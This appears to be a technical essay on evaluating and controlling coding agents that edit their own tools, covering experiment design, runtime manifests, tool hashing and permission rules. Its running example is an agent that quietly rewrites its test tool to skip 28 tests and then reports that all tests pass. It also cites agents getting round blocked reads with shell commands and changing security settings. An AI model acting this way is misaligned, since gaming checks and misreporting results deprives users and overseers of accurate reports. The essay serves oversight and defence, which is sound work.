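*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) follows 20 models through sequences of tasks in environments that change between tasks. The agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use over the three tasks before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected, and 11.21 by the fourth. Because the increase was mostly gone by then, a team that measures only long-run averages could miss it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) models the set of available tools as a random process that adds and revises tools from round to round.

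### A frozen arm and a mutable arm

To find out how much runtime mutations contribute to divergence, a team can run the same tasks in a frozen arm, where tools can't change during a session, and a mutable arm, where they can.

1. Choose the tasks, and write down the smallest difference that would change a decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends doing this before seeing any results, so that the result can't redefine what counts as a success.
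2. Start both arms from the same model version, sampling settings, prompts, repository revision, harness version and tools. In the frozen arm, make the tool and extension files read-only and turn off live reload.
3. Judge each run from outside. When the agent finishes, run the original 240 tests on the final repository with a copy of `run_tests` that the agent could never edit. Otherwise the mutable arm could win by skipping tests.
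4. Restore the whole machine between runs, including the user's home directory.
5. Alternate the arms, so that a change in the provider's service affects both equally.
6. Record the tool name, arguments and code hash for every call, and compute similarity within each arm and between the arms.

The arms can easily differ in more than one way. Jarmak had to abandon a planned comparison because one arm transformed the repository before the agent saw it, although the task labels matched. Here the mistake is likely to be in the prompt. If only the mutable arm's prompt includes a message encouraging the agent to build tools, the experiment measures the combined effect of the message and the permission to change tools.

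The analysis should also keep every run in the arm it started in. An agent is probably more likely to edit its test tool when the tests are slow or the task is going badly, so if mutable runs that edited a tool were compared with those that didn't, the edit would appear to have caused a problem that came before it.

Suppose similarity is 0.85 within the frozen arm and 0.75 within the mutable arm. Dissimilarity rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so the freedom to change tools accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25, or 40% of the variation in the mutable arm. This share can also be negative, for instance if most runs write the same helpful tool and become more alike. The share doesn't measure whether the agent's routine changed, but similarity between the arms can reveal this. If both arms scored 0.85 internally but only 0.60 against each other, changing the tools would have moved the agent to a different routine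 without making it less predictable.

Ten runs of a task give 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations because each run appears in nine of them. Yagubyan found only moderate stability with ten runs per task and suggests at least 30.

### How many runs it takes

Differences in success are expensive to detect. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent runs needed in each arm:

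n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 70% from 60% takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 runs an arm and 700 in all. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370 an arm. Detecting the 14-point gain that Xia and colleagues reported on 50 problems would take about 170 independent runs an arm.

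Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed, because hard tasks tend to be hard in both arms and the comparison can subtract that shared difficulty. If the paired outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, about 180 tasks, each run once per arm, would be enough to distinguish a 70% pass rate from a 60% one. McNemar's test is the right analysis for such data, and it uses only the tasks where one arm passed and the other failed. Running 35 tasks ten times each gives much weaker evidence about other tasks than running 350 different tasks once each, although both take 350 runs.

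Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 4,500 task attempts, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs.

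An average can also hide how unreliable an agent is on individual tasks. One tested agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. If an arm with mutable tools matched the frozen arm's average but solved a smaller share of tasks all five times, the tool changes would be making the agent less reliable.

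In a smaller example from Jarmak's own evaluation tool, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with one task contributing a lead of 0.300. After three repeats per configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

A team that can't do hundreds of runs can use Ye's branching design to answer a narrower question. The team saves the whole session just after the edit at step 12, then continues from that point many times, half with the edited `run_tests` and half with the original code silently restored. All the continuations share the same first 12 steps, including the agent's record of making the edit, so the comparison isolates the effect of the code. It can't show how often agents make such edits, or what this agent would have done if it hadn't tried to make one. Forking just before step 12 and blocking the edit would come closer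 to answering the second question.

### Machines and live services

The machine an agent runs on can also change its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than when the benchmark's recommended resources were strictly enforced. That is more than half the difference the 700-run experiment is designed to detect.

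Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success didn't change significantly, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Loosening the limits further raised success by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could now install large packages or run memory-intensive tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

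Both arms need equal limits, but that may not be enough. Skipping 28 slow tests saves time and perhaps memory, so the mutable arm could finish more tasks under a tight limit simply because it runs fewer slow tests. That advantage might disappear under a generous limit. A team should therefore count the runs that hit a limit in each arm and repeat part of the experiment with higher limits.

Tools that query live services also add variation, because the right answer may change between runs. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), StableToolBench replaces the live services with virtual ones backed by a cache, so outages and updates don't affect the score. But a cache alone can't answer a call that nobody has made before, and an agent that writes new tools is likely to make such calls.

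*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the services live and updates the answer instead. Each of its 101 tasks has a plan listing the tool calls that solve it, and experts checked these plans by hand. During a test, a reference agent follows the plan while the agent under test works independently, and a language model compares the two results. Both agents query the services at nearly the same time, so a new price or a newly opened issue shouldn't count against the tested agent.

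This method handles changes in data better than changes in tools, because the plan itself can fail if a server renames a tool or adds a required argument. The grading could also be biased, since GPT-4.1 both follows the reference plan and judges the results. The timing is the useful part for the two-arm experiment, because starting a frozen and a mutable run of the same task together gives both roughly the same outside world.

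### Scoring an agent that keeps its edits

The two-arm experiment resets the agent after every task. Agents that are meant to keep their changes and improve pose a different scoring problem, because they change during the benchmark.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the period when the harness changes from the test. The system starts with a minimal harness with only a shell tool. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4 attempts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a second agent analyses the recorded runs, and a third edits the harness, including its tools, prompt and memory. Every edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. The system checks the prediction in the next round and reverts edits that didn't help. The editing agent can't write to the verifier, the run records or the model settings, so it can't improve results by skipping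 tests.

Success rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that guided the edits. The system also keeps the best-scoring version of the harness, which favours rounds that scored well by luck. To test whether the gain was general, Lin and colleagues froze the harness and tried it on other tasks and with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6%, against 75.2% for the original harness. This difference of two problems out of 500 is well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, although the frozen harness did use 12% fewer tokens. With models from three other families, the frozen harness beat the original by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but again on the Terminal-Bench tasks. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the edits help other models, but weak evidence that they raise success on other kinds of task.

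A fair report on an agent that edits its own harness would give the starting harness's score, the frozen final harness's score on tasks not used during editing, and the cost of the editing rounds. If the agent will keep editing itself in use, the report would also need a score with editing switched on. Task order can affect that score, and several runs with the tasks shuffled would show by how much.

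Adding up the effects of individual edits doesn't give their combined effect. When Lin and colleagues put the new memory, tools and middleware (code that runs around each model call) into the original harness one at a time, the gains summed to 11.1 points. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. The complete harness, with all four changes, gained only 7.3 points.

A reviewer also cannot rely on the editing agent's own forecast of what a change will do. The agent predicted about half of the tasks that the next round fixed, roughly five times the rate of random guessing, but only 11.1% of the tasks that an edit broke.

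## Giving every changeable part a version

The two-arm experiment works only if the team knows which version of a tool each call used, and many teams keep no versions. When Jarmak audited her own contribution pipeline in 2026, she found that all thirteen of its workflow skills were local files with no version history or backup. The files persisted between sessions, so nothing looked wrong, but if an agent had edited one, she would have had no original to compare it with or restore. She has since moved them into a versioned repository.

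A team can avoid this by freezing the runtime during each task or by giving every change to the runtime a version.

### Freezing the tools or versioning the changes

*NeoWorld-3* (Soong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rebuilds objects and rooms as editable 3D models from photographs. Each task selects a tool library at launch and keeps that copy until it ends. New tools are developed between tasks. The harness saves the code that the agent writes for itself and groups snippets that differ only in details such as a number or a part name. If a group appears in many runs, takes the agent many turns and tends to come before successful edits, the library probably lacks a tool. A candidate tool must pass tests and a trial on a matched pair of tasks before joining the next version of the library.

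Frozen tools are much easier to review because one list of versions covers the whole run, and any two runs launched from the same library have the same tools. If `run_tests` were frozen, the edit at step 12 would fail. The agent could still run only 212 tests through the shell, but the command would show which tests the agent had left out.

While the library is frozen during a task, an agent without the right tool has to write the same workaround again and again. It isn't yet clear that development between tasks makes up for this. In Soong and colleagues' first trials, one attempt ended in a decision to change nothing. The other produced a helper that passed its checks, but the agent didn't use it in the paired task, so the library gained no tools. Freezing the library also doesn't hold constant all the code that runs, because two of the agent's tools run code that the agent writes.

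A version can also disappear while someone still depends on it. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested six calls that were waiting to run when the tool server moved to another release. Tying each call to its original release stopped all six from running, although three would have had the same effect under the new release.

Live reload lets an agent add a missing tool or fix a broken one immediately. Xia and colleagues' agent wrote a script for printing MARC files, which was useful only because the agent could call it in the same session. If `run_tests` crashed because of a wrong path, an agent with live reload could fix the path and continue, while an agent with frozen tools would have to work around the problem until someone released a new version. But live reload requires the harness to keep more records, because a single list of versions no longer describes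 the run.

*Agyn* (2026) is an open-source platform for running agents. An organisation defines an agent's prompt, model, tools and resource limits in text files, using the infrastructure tool Terraform. Each change has a version, and colleagues can review it as they would review code, or roll it back. Later messages use the updated definition without a restart. However, this process is too slow for an agent that needs a tool in its next step.

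Freezing is the better choice when the run must serve as evidence, as in a benchmark or a release check. For one-off work in an unfamiliar project, versioned changes are probably worth the extra record-keeping. A team can also split the tools by purpose, freezing those that check the work, such as `run_tests` and the type checker, and letting the agent write the rest. That would have prevented the problem in the date-parsing example while still allowing the MARC script. Even a fully frozen run needs a record of versions at the start and the end to show that the freeze held.

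### Writing the runtime manifest

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, observe that vendors' model and agent cards don't show the sequence of configurations within a run. The harness can record this sequence by producing a series of runtime manifests.

1. Before the first model request, the harness records the version or content hash of every part that can change: its own code, the model, the system prompt and instruction files, the tools, the permission settings, the installed packages and the repository.
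2. For each tool, it computes separate hashes of the description, the argument schema, the code and the dependencies. A single combined hash would show that the tool had changed but not where.
3. It writes the manifest in a fixed format, hashes it, and stores it under that hash. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposed registry for agents, does the same with the manifests of published agents, so that nobody can alter one without changing its name. The harness also has to store the content behind each hash, because nobody can recover the old code of `run_tests` from its fingerprint.
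4. When any part of the runtime changes, the harness issues a new manifest before it executes another call. The new manifest names the previous one, the step and the cause.
5. The harness stamps each model request and each tool call with the manifest in force at that moment.

Suppose that the agent corrects the date parser at step 9 and that `run_tests` times out at step 11, which prompts the edit at step 12. The tool's file is in the user's home directory, outside the repository. The harness would write these two manifests (the fingerprints are invented and shortened):

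| Entry | Manifest M1 | Manifest M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous manifest | none | M1 |
| Cause | session start | agent edited `run_tests` at step 12; harness reloaded it |
| Harness code | `4f1c` | `4f1c` |
| Model name sent to the provider | unchanged | unchanged |
| System prompt and instruction files | `c27e` | `c27e` |
| `run_tests`: description | `7b20` | `7b20` |
| `run_tests`: argument schema | `e913` | `e913` |
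| `run_tests`: code | `3c5a` | **`91d4`** |
| `run_tests`: dependencies | `a06e` | `a06e` |
| Other tools | `58bb` | `58bb` |
| Permission settings | `d3f0` | `d3f0` |
| Installed packages | `19ac` | `19ac` |
| Repository when the harness wrote the manifest | R1 | R2 |

To check the claim at step 19, a reviewer finds the last call to `run_tests`, which is stamped M2. M2 differs from M1 only in the repository, which changed with the date fix, and in the code of `run_tests`. The reviewer opens both stored versions of that code and sees the instruction to skip 28 tests.

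The manifest has to describe the code the harness has loaded, which may differ from the code on disk. If the reload comes one step late, a hash of the file would wrongly mark the call at step 13 as a 212-test run. The safest method is to read the file once, hash those bytes, and load the tool from the same bytes. A call running during a reload should keep the stamp it started with.

A call can also wait between the model's request and its execution, so the harness should record the tool's version at both points. In one of Kim and Kang's experiments, a model running in Codex left out an optional recipient because the tool's description gave a safe default. While the call waited for permission, the tool changed to a version with a different default. Codex kept the original call, and all 12 calls held this way took effect under the new default. A reviewer who had only the version recorded at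 execution would conclude that the model had read and accepted the new description.

Comparing each new manifest with the first one, as well as with its predecessor, helps show the combined effect of several changes. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval that governed that tool. Each change might look acceptable on its own, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's authority.

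A manifest doesn't record what a tool holds in memory. If a reload clears a cache or resets a counter, two sessions can have identical manifests and still behave differently. Jarmak's advice on saved state applies here. Each snapshot should record the point in the event log up to which it is complete and the software versions that can read it, and a program that can't interpret a snapshot should reject it instead of loading part of it.

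### What a tool's hash has to cover

Spinov's *The MCP Tool Your Agent Calls Changed Its Schema. It Didn't Notice* gives short working code for hashing a tool's definition. It treats the hashes like a lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency in a software project. The code takes the tool's description and argument schema, sorts the keys, removes optional spaces, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the resulting text. Sorting keeps the hash the same if a server returns the same definition with its fields in a different order. Before each call, the program computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

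Including a tool's description in the hash catches changes that a check of the argument types would miss. In one of Spinov's examples, a tool keeps an integer argument called `limit`, but its description changes from the maximum number of results to a page number. An agent that asks for 50 rows now gets page 50, with no error. In total, the definitions of four of the five invented tools change. Comparing hashes flags all four, while a server that accepts unknown arguments would reject only one of the four outdated calls and return the wrong data for the other three. These examples show that the method works, but not how often servers make such changes.

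Spinov's method would give `run_tests` the same hash before and after step 12, because the agent edited only the code. Kim and Kang found the same problem in released software. Two versions of the reference MCP server for Git, from November and December 2025, give the model the same relevant definition, but the older one treats a certain argument as a Git option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects it. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, similarly changed data in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the same call. An agent that compared only definitions could not tell the versions apart.

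Hashing the tool's own file isn't always enough either. `run_tests` may be a few lines that start pytest, the usual test program for Python projects. An agent could then skip the 28 slow tests by editing pytest's configuration file, without changing the hash of `run_tests`. The dependency hash should cover the modules the tool imports, the configuration files it reads, the packages it uses and the environment variables that affect it. Kim and Kang identify an implementation by its artifact (the program file or package), configuration, flags and dependencies.

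A test program also depends on the operating system and the processor, so it's hard to decide how much to record. If the tools run in a container, the hash of the container image covers most of this, and the manifest then needs only the files and settings that come from outside the image. The manifest should also include the account or session that a tool uses. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, a model called a task-list server to get its tasks in an empty session. The connection dropped, and the call then reached a different session with somebody else's task in it, although the tool's definition and the arguments hadn't changed.

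Content hashes produce some false alarms, because fixing a typo in a comment changes the hash just as skipping 28 tests does. These false alarms are acceptable because a reviewer can dismiss a changed comment in seconds, whereas a program that tried to ignore harmless edits would have to decide which edits are harmless.

### Tools and models that someone else runs

When a tool runs on another company's server, the harness can hash the definition it receives but usually can't access the code. An MCP call contains the tool's name and arguments, but neither the call nor the server's address identifies the program that will handle it. Kim and Kang placed four copies of GitHub's MCP server, two of version 1.3 and two of version 1.4, behind a load balancer that chose between them at random. If a call doesn't specify whether a new repository should be private, version 1.4 makes it private and version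 1.3 makes it public. When the model relied on the newer definition and omitted this setting, its call therefore created a public repository whenever it reached an older copy. During a gradual update like this, a remote tool has no single version for the manifest to record.

The harness can still record the server's address, the hash of the definition, any version number the server reports, the account, the time, the full arguments and the full output. The manifest should mark the version number as "reported", since the harness can't check it. It should also include an entry marked "unknown" for any code that nobody could observe, because a reviewer might take a missing entry to mean that the code had not changed.

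A willing operator can provide more. In Kim and Kang's prototype, a gateway in front of the tools issues each tool a signed credential that records the hash of its definition and the program that belongs to it. The gateway refuses a call if the credential doesn't match. The reviewer still has to trust whoever registered the program. If a project publishes its server, as GitHub does, a team can avoid much of the problem by running a fixed version on its own machine, where the harness can hash it. The team still can't fix the version of the service behind that server or hash it.

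A harness could also make calls depend less on the version by filling in all optional arguments from the definition the model read, so that a later change of default makes no difference. For example, GitHub's old and new versions both created a private repository when the agent explicitly asked for one. Filling in arguments wouldn't help if the new version gave the same argument another meaning.

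Hosted models pose a similar problem, because the provider keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on its own machines. Even recording the model's name requires care. *ScarfBench* (2026), a benchmark for moving Java applications from one framework to another, lists the model named in each agent's configuration file next to the one its start script requested. One agent's file named Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the script requested a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another's named GPT-5.4, but the script passed no model name, so the settings of the Codex program or the user's account decided which model ran. A manifest copied from these configuration files would have been wrong for the first agent and unverified for the second.

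The harness should record the model name from each request it sends and the name in the provider's response. It should also keep the sampling settings, the time, any request identifier, and the complete request and response. Keeping these records doesn't fix which weights the provider uses, and a provider can change its serving software without changing the model's name. The three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 would not have appeared in a manifest. But a team that had recorded the time of each request could have found the affected sessions once Anthropic had published the dates.

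A team that must pin the weights has to run an open-weight model itself. It can then hash the weight files and record the serving software, GPU type and numerical precision. The same weights can still produce different text when the batch size or hardware changes, as the earlier experiments with greedy decoding showed.

### What Git records and what it misses

The repository changes much more often than the tools do. If every edit to a source file created a new manifest, the few runtime changes would be hard to find. It's better for the harness to record the repository's state with each tool call and use the manifest for everything else.

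Many teams would use Git for this, recording the starting commit and the final diff. The starting commit needs checking. In Jarmak's system for coordinating agents, a controller once gave several agents the wrong starting revision. A guard that read the repository's actual state blocked one commit, but other work had already begun.

The final diff leaves out more. By default, `git diff` doesn't show new files that haven't been added to Git, ignored files, or anything outside the repository, such as a tool in the user's home directory. It shows nothing if the agent has committed its work. As Jarmak points out, a clean working folder can mean that an attempt committed valid work or that it did nothing, and only the revision history shows which. A final diff also omits changes that the agent made and later undid. Even if `run_tests` were stored in the repository, an agent that restored the original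 at step 18 would leave only the date fix in the final diff, although the last test run had skipped 28 tests.

Entire, a tool that stores agent sessions in Git, takes snapshots as the agent works. Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood* describes the process, based on Claude Code's explanation of the tool's source code.

1. When the agent finishes responding to the user, Entire reads the transcript that Claude Code keeps and lists the files that the agent changed with its editing tools.
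2. It builds a snapshot in memory by applying those changes to the latest commit, and saves it on a separate local branch. The user's own branch and files stay as they were. If the snapshot matches the previous one, Entire skips it.
3. When the user commits, Entire adds a line with a checkpoint number to the commit message. It copies the session's transcript, prompts and summary to a permanent branch that shares no history with the code, and deletes the temporary branch.
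4. When the user pushes the code, Entire pushes the permanent branch too, so colleagues can go from a commit to the session behind it.

Git stores identical files only once, so frequent snapshots take up little space. Danjou also lists three drawbacks. Anyone who can read the repository can read the full transcripts. The permanent branch keeps growing because Entire has no rule for deleting old sessions. If a team combines several commits into one when merging, the checkpoint numbers disappear, so the merged commit no longer links to its sessions.

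The timing of snapshots is a bigger problem for a reviewer of the date-parsing run, because all 19 steps belong to one response and Entire would take only one snapshot, at the end. Danjou describes the permanent branch as holding the transcript but no copies of the source files from intermediate states. The list of changed files comes from calls to editing tools, so it would probably miss a file that the agent changed with a shell command.

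Agents seem to change files through the shell fairly often. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) examined published runs of PAUSE, a system meant to give an agent a plan before it edits source code. With the Pi harness, PAUSE watches for requests to the editing tool. In 136 runs, it never stepped in even though the final patch changed an existing Python file. In 90 of these, a request to the editing tool failed, and the agent then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. In one run on Django, the editing tool returned an error three times before the agent turned to `sed`, a command-line text editor.

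Most of these cases are probable rather than certain, because a command that looks like a write may have changed nothing. Varun could confirm a change in only seven runs, in which the agent happened to read the same part of a file just before and just after the command and got different text. The other runs had no record of the files at each step, and later analysis could not recover one.

### Checking the files around every action

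Varun's remedy is to check the files themselves. In his own experiments, the harness computes a SHA-256 hash of every regular Python file in the repository before and after each action. It stores the paths whose hashes changed, along with the tool's result and exit code. It records changes the same way whether the agent used an editing tool, a shell command or a Python script. Afterwards, a separate program rebuilds the starting commit, repeats the recorded actions, and checks whether each one produces the same result and hashes. In one set of 240 runs, 236 matched exactly. The other four had matching file hashes and differed only in the text of failed attempts to install packages without network access.

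The check worked on 39 actions that Varun constructed, including copying one file over another and editing a file through a script. In the main study, which used real agents, only 15 of 76 runs changed any Python file, and in all 15 the first change came through the editing tool. The check has therefore not yet detected a real agent making its first change through the shell.

For the date-parsing example, the check would also need to cover more files, because Varun hashes only Python files inside the repository and would miss an edit to pytest's configuration file or to a tool in the home directory. The check would also miss a change that a command makes and undoes before it finishes. If a background process writes to a file between two actions, the check might attribute the change to the wrong action or to none.

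A harness can extend the check to other file types with Git itself. Before and after each call, it adds all files to a temporary index (Git's list of what the next commit will contain) and asks Git to write them out as a tree. Git returns one hash for the whole state and stores a copy of whatever is new, without touching the user's branch. Ignored files and the folders that hold tools and settings need to be added separately. With this in place, the record of the run could look like this:

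| Step | Event | Manifest | Repository state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agent corrects the date parser | M1 | R1 → R2 |
| 11 | `run_tests` starts 240 tests and times out | M1 | R2 |
| 12 | Agent edits `run_tests`; harness reloads it | M1 → M2 | R2 |
| 13 | `run_tests` runs 212 tests, all pass | M2 | R2 |
| 19 | Agent reports that all tests pass | M2 | R2 |

The calls at steps 11 and 13 ran on the same repository state, so a change to the project's code did not cause the timeout to become a pass. The manifests differ in the code of `run_tests`, so that is the first place to look for the cause. A record with only the repository state would show two different results for the same code and no reason for the difference.

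*AgentHub* ties evidence to versions in a similar way. Each evidence record includes the method, the inputs, the outputs, and the agent version and manifest hash it applies to. If the harness stored the result of step 13 this way, "all tests pass" would always be linked to M2, whose test tool ran 212 tests.

### A history for each piece of code

Snapshots show what changed between two moments, but not why a particular line is the way it is. Git's `blame` command finds the last commit that touched a line, but an agent's commit may combine a dozen separate repairs. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) keeps a history for each snippet of code instead. Its agent writes a program, generates tests for it, runs them, and repairs the code, for up to six rounds. Whenever a repair changes a snippet, the system stores the test that failed, its output, the round and the model's explanation.

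TraceCoder identifies each snippet by a short text key and orders the snippets alphabetically by key. It doesn't use line numbers because inserting a line changes the numbers of all the lines below it. A snippet inserted between keys `0` and `1` gets the key `0V`, and every other snippet keeps its key. When a repair changes a snippet, the system marks the old version as disabled and links the new version to the old one. To rebuild the file as it was in round 3, the system takes the snippets created by then and not yet disabled, and sorts them by key.

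In tests on 30 short programming tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, about 30% of the snippets on average had at least one recorded repair. The databases were typically 52 to 68 kilobytes, so storage is unlikely to be an obstacle at this scale. Alssadi and colleagues don't test the method on a large repository where several agents are working.

Some entries in this history are also more trustworthy than others. The output of a failed test comes directly from the program that ran it, but the explanation is the model's account of the problem and may be wrong.

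If a history like this covered the agent's tools as well as the project, a reviewer could trace the line that skips 28 tests to step 12. But TraceCoder is designed for repairs prompted by failed tests, and no failed test prompted this edit. The agent changed `run_tests` because the tool was slow, so the system would also need to accept other causes, such as a timeout or a user's request, and allow edits with no recorded cause.

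## Deciding who may change what

A version history can show that the agent edited `run_tests` at step 12, but not whether the harness should have allowed the edit. That depends on what the user permitted, and a user who lets an agent run a test tool may not realise that the agent can also rewrite it.

### Why using a tool and changing it need separate permissions

A user might let the agent call `run_tests` without asking each time, knowing that the tool only runs tests. If the agent can also edit the tool, this permission covers whatever code the agent puts in the file. The new code could delete a folder, and the harness would still treat the call as approved by the user. Permission to edit a tool is therefore at least as powerful as permission to do everything the tool can do.

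Permission to change the rules is even more powerful, because an agent that has it can grant itself the other permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In three of them, an agent allowed to write to the project could change the editor's security settings.

Reloading should also require its own permission. Editing a tool's file doesn't change the tool until the harness loads the new version, so the agent can draft freely and the user can decide whether the draft replaces the old version. The agent could still run the draft through the shell, but only under the shell's rules.

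The defaults below would suit a team that doesn't yet know how its agent behaves.

| Action | Default | What speaks for loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Call an unchanged tool | Allow inside the project, ask outside it | The task regularly needs a particular outside folder, such as a package cache |
| Delete data or overwrite shared history | Ask every time | The team has tested a way to restore what was lost |
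| Draft a tool without loading it | Allow | Already open |
| Load a new tool | Ask once for that version | The tool runs in the same sandbox as the shell, so it adds no access |
| Reload an edited tool | Ask, and show the difference from the approved version | An automatic test compares the old and new behaviour |
| Edit or reload a tool that checks the work | Refuse during the task | Someone will run the original checks afterwards |
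| Connect a tool server, or accept its new version | Ask | The team runs a fixed version itself |
| Change permission rules, hooks or logging | Only the user, from outside the agent's session | Nothing during a session |

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely change credentials. The team should record every proposal in a class, including those a reviewer refused, corrected or left unanswered. If reviewers approve all of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting the target, the agent isn't ready to run queries alone.

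A short record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails on 5.8% of tool edits still has about a 5% chance of making 50 edits without a failure (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Jarmak adds that a record applies to only one combination of model, prompts and harness version, so reliability has to be assessed again when any of them changes. An agent that rewrites its own harness could therefore need a new assessment in every session.

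### Five rules for granting permission

Each of these rules prevents a particular failure.

1. A grant attaches to a version and not to a name. If the harness stores only "the user allows `run_tests`", the grant carries over to whatever code has that name at step 13. Storing the tool's content hash with the grant prevents this.
2. A changed tool needs a fresh decision. In Kim and Kang's Codex experiment, calls that were waiting for permission took effect even though the tool had since changed. The harness should compare hashes again just before it executes a call. If they differ, it should ask again, even if a broader rule such as "allow all shell commands" would cover the call.
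3. A reload cannot widen its own scope. If a tool's file declares what the tool needs, such as network access, and the harness simply accepts the declaration, editing the tool also changes its permissions. The new version should receive only the access that the old version had and the new one still requests. The user decides on anything more as a separate request.
4. A grant expires. According to *Configure permissions*, part of Claude Code's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently for a shell command in a given project folder. A permanent grant for a test command still applies months later, when the model and the test configuration may both be different. The end of the session is a safer default.
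5. The harness records every refusal. In five of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could read it with the shell command `cat`. A log of executed calls would show only an ordinary shell command, without the refusal that came before it.

At step 12, these rules would keep the edit from taking effect. The agent saves its new version of `run_tests`, but the harness finds a grant only for the old hash. Because `run_tests` checks the agent's work, the harness refuses to load the new version, records the refusal and reports it to the agent. At step 13 the old version, still loaded, runs all 240 tests and probably times out again.

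The agent could then ask for a longer time limit or propose a separate tool called `run_fast_tests`. If the user prefers to allow the edit as an exception, the harness shows that the edit skips 28 tests and grants permission for that version until the session ends. "All tests pass" would still mean that 212 tests passed, but the user would have accepted this beforehand. If nobody is there to answer, the old version stays. This takes longer, but it doesn't change what a passing result means.

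### What Claude Code and Codex ask about

OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user. By default, network access is off and the local sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For exceptions, OpenAI recommends rules that allow or forbid a command outside the sandbox, or prompt the user first, depending on how the command begins.

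Codex also has separate switches for two actions, which Vaughan (2026) describes in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, a post on his developer blog. One controls whether the agent may ask for wider permissions during a session, and the other controls approval for skills that contain scripts. Vaughan suggests turning off the skill approval prompts for a library that the team has audited. This is reasonable only if the agent can't edit the library, because the audit doesn't cover later changes.

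Settings files can also weaken protections. According to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a project's settings file in Codex overrides the user's own only if the user has marked the project as trusted. A downloaded repository therefore can't silently lower the protections. Companies can also restrict which approval and sandbox settings their developers may choose.

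Claude Code starts from one of six permission modes listed in Anthropic's *permission modes*. They range from a default, in which Claude Code asks before doing anything except reading, to `bypassPermissions`, in which it runs everything without asking. Users can add rules for particular tools, and *permission modes* notes that a rule denying a tool applies even in bypass mode. Anthropic also says that only bypass mode and some planning sessions automatically approve writes to certain protected paths, including those that hold Claude Code's own configuration. This protection comes close to a separate permission for changing the rules, although a user who chooses bypass mode gives it up.

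Users can also grant or revoke access through a hook, a program of their own that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so text in a prompt or instruction file can't change what Claude Code allows.

Calling an edited tool would probably not trigger a new approval prompt in Claude Code or Codex. Making the edit may trigger one, since Claude Code's default mode requires approval to change a file and Codex requires it to write outside the workspace. But after the edit, the next call has the same name or command as before. Anthropic explains that a matching allow rule approves the tool in Claude Code. The rule for `run_tests` would still match, because the match doesn't depend on the code behind the name. Kim and Kang's experiment suggests that Codex behaves similarly.

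A team could use a hook to tie grants to versions. Before each call, the hook would hash the tool's code and refuse the call if the hash isn't in a list that the agent can't write to. This leaves a small gap, because the file could change between the check and the execution.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Asking for approval again after every change means more prompts, and people may start approving them without reading. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In one of their tests, Codex asked for approval of a multi-line shell script just to replace a word in a file.

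The reports can't show how common careless approval is, because people report harm and rarely mention approvals that went well. They show that approval prompts often fail because there are too many of them or because they don't give the user enough information.

Asking the user again when a tool changes needn't cause either problem. The date-parsing run would have one extra prompt in 19 steps, and "this version skips 28 of 240 tests" is much easier to judge than a shell script. But an agent that writes several tools per task, as Xia and colleagues' agent is encouraged to do, would interrupt the user more often. The team would then need to let software make some of the decisions.

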